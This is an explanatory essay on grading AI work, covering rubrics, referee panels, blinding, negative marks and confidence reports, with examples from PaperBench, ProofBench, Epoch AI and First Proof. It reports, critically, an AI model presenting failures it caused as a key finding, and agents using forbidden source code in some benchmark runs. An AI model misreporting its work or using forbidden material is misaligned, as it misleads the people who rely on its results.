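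The opposite mistake is to leave out a gate where one is needed. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an AI judge graded three AI-written legal judgments, using the official committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The AI judge gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, whereas the committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for what lawyers call cardinal errors. Nobody tested whether a written rule about cardinal errors would have corrected the AI judge. Human examiners also disagree about which errors are cardinal, so a rubric should list them in advance.

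### PaperBench's weighted tree

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. Each paper's rubric is a tree. The top requirement is to replicate the paper's main contributions, and the branches divide this into smaller requirements. The researchers kept dividing until they thought an expert could check each final requirement, or leaf, in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors.

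A judge marks each leaf pass or fail, and each higher requirement gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. The weights reflect importance rather than difficulty. Suppose a paper has two contributions with weights 3 and 1, and the first has three leaves: correct code (weight 1), a successful run (1) and results that match the paper's (2). An agent that writes and runs the code correctly but gets the wrong results earns 2/4, or 50%, for the first contribution. If it fully replicates the second, its total is (3 × 50% + 1 × 100%)/4, or 62.5%, even though it didn't replicate the main result.

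Starace and colleagues wanted this kind of partial credit so that the benchmark could register gradual improvement. This was reasonable at the time. The best agent averaged 21.0%, and people who had or were working towards machine-learning PhDs reached 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours. A gate that required every leaf to pass would almost certainly have failed all of them and shown no difference between them.

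Partial credit is a less reliable guide to the final result. In a cheaper version of the benchmark, the judge marks only the leaves about whether the code looks correct. OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4% on this version, and these scores correlated only weakly with its scores on the full benchmark (0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

The benchmark has two gates. An agent that submits no script for reproducing its results gets zero on every leaf about running the code or matching the results. An agent that uses forbidden material, such as the paper's original code, gets zero for the whole paper; this happened in 10 of 646 runs. Even though each leaf is small, a human expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so an AI judge does the routine grading.

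### ProofBench's seven points

A competition proof doesn't need a rubric tree with hundreds of leaves. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProofBench, a set of 435 AI-written proofs for 145 competition problems. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme specific to the problem.

One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad concerns a polynomial with no repeated roots, whose divisors of a given degree k each have at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that the polynomial has a non-real root. The marking scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two of the divisors have a zero coefficient in the same position, and 2 for deducing that a related polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients. The last 2 points are for a lemma that a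 polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients cannot have all its roots real and distinct, which completes the proof by contradiction.

The scheme also has caps, such as a maximum of 5 points for a proof with a flawed lemma. This cap changes little. A proof that gets everything right except the lemma already has 5 points, so the cap only removes the single point that a partial proof of the lemma could earn. A proof that fails to establish the result can still get 71%. To turn these scores into verdicts, someone has to choose a threshold. A threshold of 6 would fail the proof with the flawed lemma but accept one that loses a single point for not justifying the reduction.

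Five experts graded the proofs, with 41% graded by more than one expert. Their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. That is good agreement on scores, but not necessarily on verdicts, because a 5 and a 6 differ by only one point but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. An AI model wrote the marking schemes from reference solutions, and the experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable and high-quality. Their instructions were to use the scheme as a reference rather than a rigid checklist, so they could allow for weaknesses in the rest.

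### Epoch AI's employee standard

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, treats only a rubric score of 100% as a sign that it could safely hand a task to an AI model. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on which Epoch would evaluate an employee. Epoch's staff would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

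Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean automation is 65% complete, because models may be meeting the easier items. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output length too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An agent could earn many points for the code and write-up of such an experiment, but anyone who relied on the finding would be misled.

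In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and again none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, but the verdict was the same for both. Two Claude models matched a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so a lower standard would have changed the result for that task.

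The claim that models fail every task needs qualifying, because Epoch left a basic chart-making task out of the October set on the grounds that Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If a test drops each task that models master, they will fail every remaining task however much they improve. People may not always reach 100% either. Under strict grading, Epoch's employees might fall short of their own standard, just as some merged human-written changes fell short when METR's maintainers reviewed them.

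### How rubrics fail

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still reach the wrong verdict if the rubric is bad. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) studied 85 rubrics from five sources used to evaluate or train AI systems, and identified eight kinds of failure. The table shows how common each kind was in human-written and AI-generated rubrics.

| Failure | What is wrong | Human-written | AI-generated |
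|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Vague terms with no objective anchor | 53% | 87% |
| Non-atomic | Several requirements in one criterion, or no clear scoring structure | 26% | 60% |
| Ungrounded | The judge must check a fact without enough information | 42% | 47% |
| Misaligned or rigid | The wrong goal, or needlessly strict requirements | 63% | 20% |
| Missing criteria | Nothing covers an expected requirement | 47% | 37% |
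| Redundant | Two criteria cover the same requirement | 26% | 23% |
| Low signal | Good and bad answers get nearly the same score | 21% | 40% |
| Hackable | An answer can easily get top marks without being better | 0% | 13% |

These failures lead to different errors. A missing criterion can cause false passes because the judge isn't told to look for the fault, and a rigid one can cause false fails. Vague criteria cause disagreement because each judge has to decide what "clear" or "thorough" means. The human-written rubrics were more precise than the generated ones but more often too strict or aimed at the wrong thing. Qi and colleagues suggest combining the two by having an AI model draft a broad rubric and an expert correct it. The suggestion is sensible, but the two groups of rubrics came from different benchmarks, so part of the difference between them may be due to the tasks.

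Identifying bad rubrics also takes judgement. Pairs of annotators agreed on 87% of the labels overall, but only 80% for "misaligned or rigid", since people differ about what is too strict. The number of failures in a rubric only weakly predicted whether an AI judge using it would disagree with human preferences. Rubrics had 3.66 failures on average where the judge disagreed, against 3.15 where it agreed.

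### Valid alternatives and repeated errors

Rigid rubrics do the most harm when a correct answer takes a route that the rubric's author did not foresee. Nagl explains that under German examination law, examiners may not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, although they may give a weakly argued one fewer points. They also may not count the same error twice.

An examiner needs a separate marking rule when a defensible answer to one question rules out a later one. Suppose question A is worth four points and question B, worth six, arises only if the answer to A is "yes". A candidate who gives a defensible "no" to A has nothing to write about B. Marking that answer out of ten would unfairly cap it at 40%, but marking it out of four would unfairly let a much shorter answer earn full marks.

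A candidate who wrongly answers "no" to A loses points there. The examiner should then judge later steps by whether they follow from the candidate's own answer to A, and penalise only new errors. Otherwise the candidate could lose all ten points for one early mistake. This problem arises when points are summed, but not under a gate, where a fatal error fails the answer however often it reappears.

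Zhang and colleagues had to settle similar disputes for PHYRD. They scored answers against the public question rather than against every step of the reference solution, and accepted other valid derivations. A correct final formula was not enough if the question also asked for its derivation. They did not penalize an error that the answer later explicitly corrected, but they failed an answer that left a contradiction unresolved in a required argument. If an answer disagreed with the reference solution, they checked both, since the reference could be wrong.

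In one problem, the phrase "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N" could mean derivatives with respect to N or to log N. The graders accepted either reading if the answer stated its convention and used it consistently, and they applied such decisions to every model. Nagl similarly recommends that examiners who find a defect in an exam rubric while grading document the change and regrade every script it affects.

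### Do rubrics make judges more consistent?

Rubrics probably make human judges agree more. Nagl reports this effect, citing a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby, and it is greatest when the rubric is analytic, specific to the task and accompanied by sample answers or training. In one German mock exam in public law, graders' marks spread over 5.25 points without a marking scheme and 2.94 points with one, on a scale from 0 to 18. Different groups of graders worked under the two conditions, so the scheme may not explain the whole difference, but the 44% reduction is large enough to take seriously. The remaining spread is large enough to change many grades. Judges with the same rubric still differ in severity and in how they interpret the criteria.

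Experiments with AI judges suggest that the official answer is the part of a rubric that matters most. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six AI judges grade answers to twelve questions from Taiwanese national exams. When Lin removed the criteria and levels but kept the official answer, the judges' agreement did not measurably change (0.88 before and 0.89 after, on a scale where 1 means that the judges are interchangeable). When Lin removed the official answer as well, agreement fell to 0.63 and scores rose.

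Ma and colleagues found that a marking scheme brought the scores of OpenAI's o3 model closer to those of human experts. With no supporting material, o3's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 1.68 points on the 0–7 scale. A reference solution reduced this difference to 1.33, a marking scheme to 1.07, and both together to 0.96.

The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because Lin measured whether AI judges agreed with one another, and Ma and colleagues measured whether an AI judge agreed with human experts. A marking scheme could leave the agreement between AI judges unchanged while moving all their scores closer to the experts'. An official answer is also probably more useful for grading a short exam question than a partly correct proof, where someone still has to decide how much each step is worth.

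### What rubrics leave out

Critics object that rubrics achieve this consistency by leaving out what experts notice. The best evidence for this comes from JudgmentBench, a study that Nagl reviews. Practising attorneys judged AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, with the answers written at three levels of quality. The order in which they placed the levels had a correlation of 0.91 with the true order when they compared answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they scored answers with a rubric. The attorneys could evidently tell good answers from bad, but their rubric scores mostly failed to reflect this. The rubric didn't bring much consistency either, since the attorneys agreed only moderately on their scores.

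Nagl gives two reasons for caution. The researchers created the quality levels by changing the instructions to the AI model, so every aspect of an answer improved or worsened together, which favours judging by overall impression. Real answers are often strong on one issue and weak on another, and separate criteria should help there. Also, no one had validated these rubrics against graded answers, so the result may reflect bad rubrics more than rubrics in general.

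Still, a rubric's author cannot foresee everything that matters. Nagl suggests reserving a small share of the points, perhaps a tenth, for qualities outside the list, such as a sound solution that nobody expected. The judge must justify these points in writing so that others can check the reasoning. This works for quality but not for correctness, because losing a tenth of the points is far too small a penalty for an error that invalidates a proof. A rubric for proofs should also let the judge fail the work for a fatal error not on the list, as long as the judge identifies the false step and explains why the argument fails without it.

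## Choosing judges, blinding them and settling disagreements

Two referees can apply the same rubric to the same proof and reach different verdicts. The organisers therefore have to choose the referees, decide how much to tell them about a proof's origin, and settle their disagreements. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published, has documented these steps in unusual detail.

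### A first batch without referees

The First Proof project began in February 2026 without formal judging. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, posted ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time while anyone could try to solve them. Mathematicians then discussed the attempts on a message board. Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, reports that AI systems solved at least six of the ten problems. But some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and the organisers could not always tell how much people had helped the AI systems.

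OpenAI's *first proof submissions* reports that, for some problems, people selected the best of a few attempts to enter. Someone who selects well discards wrong proofs, so the share of correct entries overstates how often the system is right.

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran the systems themselves and appointed referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three *harnesses*, programs that call AI models many times and check their work. One harness, ProofCouncil, came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the other two came from UCLA and Princeton. Each system had 24 hours for ten problems, with no human input. ProofCouncil returned nothing on one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions to judge. According to *Nature*, no earlier test had combined research-level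 problems, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

### Finding thirty referees

The problem contributors suggested mathematicians qualified to judge the solutions. After several rounds of invitations, the organisers had three referees for each problem, or thirty in all, whose names they have kept secret. The referees met at Harvard for two days. Each solution went to two or three of them, depending on how intricate the editors thought it looked. The editors based this partly on quick opinions from the problem's authors. The 39 solutions therefore needed between 78 and 117 reports, or about three or four per referee.

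That is fast compared with the half a year or more that reviewing a proof usually takes, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. The organisers paid the referees, and one organiser, Lauren Williams of Harvard, called grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task". Another, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, said the difficulty of checking the solutions was one of the main findings.

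Several of the errors show why it is worth finding specialists. On a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. The editors thought a non-expert would have struggled to pinpoint this error. All three referees noticed an error on another problem, which Larry Guth had set. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on a theorem that was essentially the statement it was supposed to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth that contains no such theorem.

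Authors who suggest referees may pick people who think as they do. The referees' comments also show that at least some of them had seen the human solution, which makes errors easier to find but could prejudice a referee against a different approach. There is some evidence that this didn't happen, since ProofCouncil solved the heat-equation problem by a method unlike the authors' own and all three referees still rated the proof essentially flawless.

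Organisers should not let entrants supply the judge. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, report that their own system, Ansatz, passed all ten problems of the second batch. The system's AI verifier had accepted full solutions to nine, and the tenth was a partial result. They acknowledge that such outcomes differ from expert validation. None of the four systems that the referees judged passed more than six problems.

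### What blinding hid

The editors gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and only they could see which system had written which solution. This kept referees from favouring a well-known company or a colleague's harness. Favouring a colleague was a real risk because research mathematicians know one another and the UCLA team included Terence Tao.

The referees' identities were less well hidden. One referee complained that a solution cited other papers on the subject but that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not". The missing paper was by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem, so at least one author was also a referee on his own problem. He was among the people best able to judge the solution, which passed despite his complaint, but he also had more reason than most to mind the missing citation.

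The animal names could not hide that every solution came from an AI system, so the results cannot show whether referees are harsher or more lenient towards AI work. The organisers had human solutions to all ten problems, each already checked by one expert. They could have mixed these in to measure how often referees reject correct work, as METR did by showing maintainers changes that their projects had already merged. To do this, the organisers would have had to withhold the human solutions from the referees and keep their authors off the panel.

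Referees also read several solutions to the same problem and compared them. One referee called a solution the most poorly written of the set, and another ranked a solution among the top two. Comparing solutions helps a referee apply the same standard to all of them, but a mediocre proof may look better after a terrible one. Giving each referee the solutions in a different random order would spread this effect across the systems.

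The last step was not blind, because the editors knew which system had produced each solution when they turned the referees' recommendations into a single verdict. This weakness would have been easy to avoid by hiding the systems' names from the editors until the verdicts were final.

### Four grades and a test for repairs

Abouzaid and colleagues asked referees to give most weight to correctness, and also to comment on novelty, exposition and citations. Each solution received one of four grades:

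- *essentially flawless*, if any remaining objections are about style;
- *minor revisions*, if it has a few errors that are easy to correct;
- *major revisions*, if there is a flaw in carrying out the strategy that needs significant work;
- *reject*, if the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The top two grades count as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions matters most. When some referees asked where it lay, the editors told them to imagine that a mathematician with the relevant knowledge had fixed the flaw. The flaw is minor if the referee would be confident enough in that fix to see "no need to review their correction", and major otherwise.

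Asking whether a repair would need a second review is a better test than asking how large the flaw is. A missing page of routine calculation may not need one, while a missing line may contain the whole difficulty. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of operators used in analysis and quantum theory. Nobody would accept such a repair without reading it, and the solution received a verdict of major revisions.

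The test is in effect a confidence threshold without a number, so two referees might both give a repair a 90% chance of working and still disagree about whether that is enough to skip the check. The answer also depends on what the referee knows. In one of the UCLA solutions, a referee found a step unclear, but further analysis showed that it follows immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. A referee who remembered the formula would not have objected.

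Nie and colleagues separated minor gaps from major ones differently when they used First Proof solutions to test their filter. They treated a gap as minor if the solution stated the needed claim and gave a coherent route to it, and nobody had verified a reason why the route fails, even if the missing lemma was hard to prove. Under First Proof's test, a referee who is unsure whether the lemma can be proved should call the gap major, but Nie and colleagues require the referee to find an actual obstruction. They used a stricter policy for competition proofs, where a missing nontrivial argument is always substantial. A pass therefore means something different in each of these settings, and the pass rates are not directly comparable.

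First Proof's scale has no grade for a referee who could not finish checking. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) distinguishes confirmed errors, unresolved gaps and omissions that affect only the exposition from "verification incomplete", which means that the check did not go deep enough to support a judgement either way. Such a grade would have been useful at Harvard, where one referee described the UCLA solution to a problem on lattices as "quite difficult to check line-by-line" and the solution was graded essentially flawless. With only four grades and two days, a referee who has found no error is likely to pass the proof.

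### How the editors settled splits

The editors rated 5 solutions essentially flawless and 12 as needing minor revisions, so 17 of the 39 passed. They rated 3 as needing major revisions and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

Their written summaries describe few real disagreements. On ProofCouncil's answer to a problem in computability theory, one referee recommended minor revisions for exposition, and the other thought the proof was essentially flawless apart from a misleading description of its strategy. The editors chose minor revisions, and the disagreement did not affect whether the solution passed.

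The referees argued longer over ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence. The proof relies on a supposed fact from the literature, but one of the sources it cites for this fact proves only a special case, and another is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time on how to prove it, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it.

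In both cases the editors took the harsher recommendation, but two cases are too few to establish a policy. Whenever the summaries report that the referees agreed on a grade, the editors followed it. As a result, similar flaws received different grades. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to the von Neumann algebra problem also cited a paper instead of proving the main technical result. One referee placed it between major revisions and rejection, but all three recommended major revisions, which became the verdict. Editors grading these two solutions side by side might well have given them the same grade.

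None of the disagreements between judges in the summaries crosses the line between minor and major revisions. But Scientific American reports that some answers fell near this "somewhat murky threshold", so it gives the best system's score as six or seven out of ten. ProofCouncil received six passes in the published verdicts, and the editors thought it plausible that it would also have solved the problem it lost to the technical fault.

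One of those six passes shows how much a verdict depends on what the judges are asked to assess. The problem was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality always holds. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for some values and found counterexamples for others, but left many undecided. All three referees recommended minor revisions. Under a rubric that required a complete answer, this solution would have failed, but so would the human one, which proves the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

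### What happens when a benchmark keeps only agreement

Once experts have judged a set of proofs, other researchers can use the verdicts to test AI judges. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) turned the second batch into FirstProofGradingBench, which has 16 of the batch's 39 solutions, with 24 errors marked by experts. The paper uses the benchmark to test an AI judge that rewrites a proof as self-contained modules and checks each one separately.

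Keeping only solutions on which the referees agree is an attractive way to build such a benchmark because it removes the most doubtful labels. But disagreement about grades cannot explain all 23 omissions. According to the editors' summaries, at least 22 solutions received the same grade from every referee who made a recommendation, so a filter on grades alone would have removed at most 17.

Keeping only the solutions on which referees agree also favours easy ones, and First Proof's way of assigning referees makes this worse. In a hypothetical set, half the solutions are easy, and a referee's pass-or-fail verdict on them is right 95% of the time. The other half are hard, and a verdict on them is right 70% of the time. Each easy solution goes to two referees and each hard one to three, and referees err independently. Two referees agree on an easy solution with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or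 about 90%, and three agree on a hard one with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³, or 37%. Discarding the solutions on which referees disagree would therefore raise the share of easy ones from half to about 71%.

An AI judge would therefore do better on the filtered set than on the original. On about 7% of the hard cases that remain, all three referees would agree on the wrong verdict, so the benchmark would also penalise an AI judge for being right. A benchmark can avoid most of this distortion by keeping the disputed solutions, labelling them as disputed, and reporting results on them separately.

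### Three scores instead of one

In the second batch, a single grade covered correctness, writing and citation. The editors ruled that a comprehensible and correct solution could not fall below minor revisions, however bad its exposition or citations. This kept poor writing or citation from obscuring the verdict on correctness, but it gave very different solutions the same grade. ProofCouncil's solution to Schwartz's problem followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels, without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected it immediately, but it received minor revisions, the same grade as a sound proof with some awkward wording.

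The third batch, in October 2026, used double-blind review and scored correctness, exposition and attribution (credit for earlier work) separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). First Proof (2026) brought thirty reviewers to Carnegie Mellon University for two days to grade five systems on ten new problems. It also introduced negative marks to give systems a reason to leave a problem blank rather than answer it wrongly. Jiang and colleagues describe a correctness scale from −1 to 1, on which a blank gets 0 and a score of at least 0.5 counts as correct.

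ProofCouncil solved nine problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Two other systems solved four and three. The fifth, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none, and every solution it submitted had major errors. Anthropic's harness, Siege, left five problems blank. Every problem received at least one correct solution.

The separate scores showed weaknesses that don't appear in the count of correct answers. Reviewers found the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil was the top system, but a third of its solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

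First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. That implies ProofCouncil solved seven in June, but the editors' verdicts list six. The problems, reviewers and scale also changed, and the page limit for human solutions rose from 8 to 12. The improvement is probably real, but a difference of two problems in ten does not measure it precisely.

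First Proof published the average of the reviewers' scores on each quality. Averaging settles disagreements, and a threshold of 0.5 makes it strict. If three reviewers gave a solution 1, 1 and −1 for correctness, the average would be 0.33 and the solution would fail, even though two of the three reviewers gave it 1. If the third reviewer gave 0 instead, the average would be 0.67 and the solution would pass.

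### When to leave an answer blank

Negative marks make an entrant consider how likely its answer is to be right. Let c be the probability that a solution is correct, and suppose that a correct solution scores +1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. The expected score from submitting is

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1.

This is above 0, the score for a blank, only if c is above 1/2. At 70% confidence, submitting gains 0.4 points on average, and at 30% it loses 0.4. On First Proof's finer scale, an entrant should likewise submit whenever its expected score is positive.

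If a wrong answer loses k points, submitting raises the entrant's expected score only when its confidence c is above k/(1 + k). A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75%, which may suit a setting where each wrong proof wastes days of an expert's time. Whatever the penalty, the organisers learn only whether the entrant's confidence is above the threshold, not its exact value.

Applying these marks to the second batch's verdicts changes the results considerably. In the table, "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" count as +1, and "major revisions" and rejections count as −1.

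| System | Passed | Failed | Blank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 3 | 1 | +3 |
| UCLA harness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Princeton harness | 1 | 9 | 0 | −8 |

Two systems that solved half of the problems score the same as one that submits nothing. This is somewhat unfair, because their teams had no reason to withhold answers in June. The Princeton team also reported technical faults that had corrupted its run.

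At least five of the 22 failed solutions included an explicit statement that they were incomplete. Under the new marks, the systems would have gained a point for each of these they withheld, and withholding them all would have saved the referees at least ten reports. But one of the five, ProofCouncil's attempt at Guth's problem, made nontrivial progress beyond the existing literature. Negative marks also discourage entrants from submitting such partial results, unless the organisers let entrants label them as partial and judge them as such.

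The incentive also depends on which number people quote. First Proof's announcement leads with the number of problems solved, which treats a blank the same as a wrong proof. A company that cares mainly about that number still has good reason to submit all ten answers.

### Majority, third judge or editor

If two judges are each right 80% of the time on a pass-or-fail question and their errors are independent, they agree on the right verdict 64% of the time, agree on the wrong one 4% of the time and disagree the remaining 32%. If a third judge like them decides the disagreements, accuracy is 64% + 32% × 80%, or 89.6%.

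Taking the majority of three judges every time is exactly as accurate as calling a third judge only after the first two disagree, because a third vote cannot change a verdict on which the first two agree. Calling the third only after a split takes an average of 2.32 reviews per solution instead of three, which matters when reviewers are scarce. However, a skipped third review would sometimes have revealed an error that the first two missed. Neither method corrects the 4% of cases in which the first two judges agree on the wrong verdict. The third judge should not see the earlier verdicts or know that there was a split, because a split would suggest that something is wrong with the proof.

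Majority voting works less well with four grades, because three referees may each choose a different one. The organisers can then take the middle grade, or first ask the referees only whether the solution passes. Counting votes also ignores the referees' reasons. If two referees pass a proof and the third gives a counterexample to one of its lemmas, the proof should not pass by majority.

A senior editor can take such reasons into account. First Proof's editors read every report and published their reasoning with each verdict, so outsiders can challenge it. An editor can also apply one standard across problems, which no single referee could do. But the verdict then depends on one person or a small board, who may know less about the topic than the referees. An editor facing a technical dispute outside their field would do better to call in another specialist than to decide it alone.

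### What discussion does to judges

Judges can also talk until they agree. In the example above, discussion can improve accuracy only in the 32% of cases where the judges disagree. It beats adding a third judge if the pair reaches the right verdict in more than 80% of those cases. This is plausible when one judge can point to a false step, because the other can check it, but less so when both see the same gap and disagree about how serious it is. The more confident or senior judge may then prevail.

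Judges who talk before reaching their verdicts can agree more often while becoming less accurate. Suppose that each of three judges is right 80% of the time, and that in half of all cases the other two adopt the first judge's view. In those cases the panel is only as accurate as one judge, so its overall accuracy falls from 89.6% to 84.8%, while the share of unanimous verdicts rises from 52% to 76%. Anyone who judged the panel by its agreement would conclude that it had improved. Statistical methods for pooling verdicts would give misleading results in the same way if they assumed that the judges' errors were independent.

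First Proof tried to limit this by letting referees ask each other mathematical questions only for clarification and instructing them to make their own judgements. The debate over the matroid solution evidently went further than clarification. It gave the referees ideas for proving the missing fact and a better sense of how hard that would be, but they did not agree on the grade.

The Ramanujan Challenge, a set of ten research-level problems in number theory, allowed much more contact. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) covers 228 submissions, which contained 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code. One mathematician evaluated answers to the main questions, another evaluated answers to one of the two open conjectures, and a separate expert reviewed code written in Lean. When a submission included Lean code, these reviewers settled their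 verdicts by discussion. They also consulted the people who wrote the questions and paid special attention to possible problems listed in AI-generated summaries.

This was a reasonable way to find errors in so much material. But the team then used the human verdicts as ground truth to measure AI judges, some of which worked from summaries produced in the same way. If a summary led a person and an AI judge to make the same mistake, it would count as agreement. With the summaries, agreement on proofs in ordinary prose fell from 66.2% to 63.3%, while agreement on code rose from 54.2% to 63.3%. The shared use of summaries could explain part of the rise on code, but not for the Lean code, which the human expert judged without them.

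Neither project recorded verdicts both before and after discussion, so we can't tell from either whether discussion made the judges more accurate. Collecting this evidence would take little effort. Each referee would record a verdict, and the exact step they object to, before talking to anyone, and the organisers would keep that record even if the referee later changed their mind. When referees disagree about whether a step is valid, they should then discuss it, because one of them can show the other the error. When they agree that there is a gap but not on how serious it is, a third judge or an editor with a written rule is a better choice than more discussion, which is likely to produce only a compromise.

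## What a judge's confidence report should say

First Proof's referees graded each solution without saying how likely their grades were to be right. An earlier panel did give a number, but it is still unclear what the number meant.

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The proof consisted of 250 pages of argument and more than 3 gigabytes of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned it to twelve referees. Thomas (2004) reports in *Welcome to the maths lab* that after four years the chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, was 99% certain that the proof was correct, but that the panel could not certify it completely. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, explained that "everywhere they looked it was just as Hales said," but that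 the proof was too large for them to look at all of it.

### Ninety-nine per cent certain of what?

The panel's 99% confidence covered parts of the proof that nobody on the panel had checked. Fejes Tóth compared the situation to experimental science, according to a letter from MacPherson quoted in *formal proofs*, a post on a mathematics mailing list. Referees of an experiment cannot certify that it is correct and can only run consistency checks.

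The full proof appeared in 2006 in another journal, *Discrete and Computational Geometry*. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) quotes the foreword, where the editors report that the reviewers were strongly convinced of "the essential correctness of the proof approach". This is a weaker claim than saying every step is right.

Frustrated by the delay, Hales had started a project in 2003 to produce a formal proof. Hales (2024) estimates in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the project took 20 work-years. The team finished in 2014 with about half a million lines of code, and at least three groups have run all the checks.

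This settled the theorem, but not the manuscript that the referees had read. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, explain that they formalised a rewritten proof and therefore cannot vouch for the original text or code. They corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. The most significant error was in the original's main estimate, the most technically difficult part of the text. Whether 99% was a reasonable number therefore depends on the claim:

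| Possible meaning of the 99% | What is known now |
|---|---|
| The Kepler conjecture is true | True |
| The general strategy works | True in outline, though the formal proof divides space into different pieces |
| Every argument in the text is complete | False; Hales and colleagues supplied a missing argument in 2009 |
| The original code has no bugs | Unknown |

Most mathematicians already believed the conjecture, so near-certainty about the first claim would have revealed little about the manuscript.

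A confidence report should start with the exact claim. Hales's team stated theirs in one sentence: for every packing of balls of radius 1, there is a constant c such that any spherical container of radius r ≥ 1, centred at the origin, contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the balls' centres. Dividing by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18, or about 0.74, plus an error term c/r that approaches zero as r grows.

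Finding no errors "everywhere they looked" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The original proof used about 100,000 linear programs, a type of optimisation problem, to rule out possible counterexamples. If a referee checked 300 of them at random and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. That would mean 1,000 wrong results, and a single one could leave a gap in the proof. But a bug would probably spoil many results, and a random sample is good at catching widespread errors. Ferguson had also done many of the calculations with entirely separate code. The referees may have had good reasons for their 99% figure, but readers can't tell what they were from the number alone.

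### Four meanings of one number

Judges may use a box marked "confidence" to report the probability that their verdict is right, the quality of the work, the strength of the evidence they examined, or how much their minds could change with more checking.

Confusing the first two can reverse the meaning of a report. Suppose a referee fails a hopeless proof and writes 10% to mean that the proof is bad. An organiser who reads the 10% as the probability that the verdict is right will conclude that the proof is probably sound.

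*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses a coin to show the difference between probability and strength of evidence. Most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and be very sure of that figure. A referee who has read one page of a proof might also say 50%, but with almost no evidence for it.

The two are still related. A paper from the National Intelligence University, a US government institution, calls them "separate but not separable". Its example of a nonsensical statement is that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, but that the analysts have low confidence in this judgement. The paper is right that nobody should be almost certain on poor evidence.

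However, good evidence can come from sources other than reading the work. Fukui submitted his argument about magic squares to a journal before he formalised it, and a reviewer declined it without looking for an error. The reviewer explained that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle mistake and that this one was very unlikely to be an exception, and suggested formalising the argument in Lean, which is how Fukui found the gap. The reviewer's near-certainty was reasonable, but it was based on the record of earlier attempts, and a reader who took it for the result of a careful check would have been misled.

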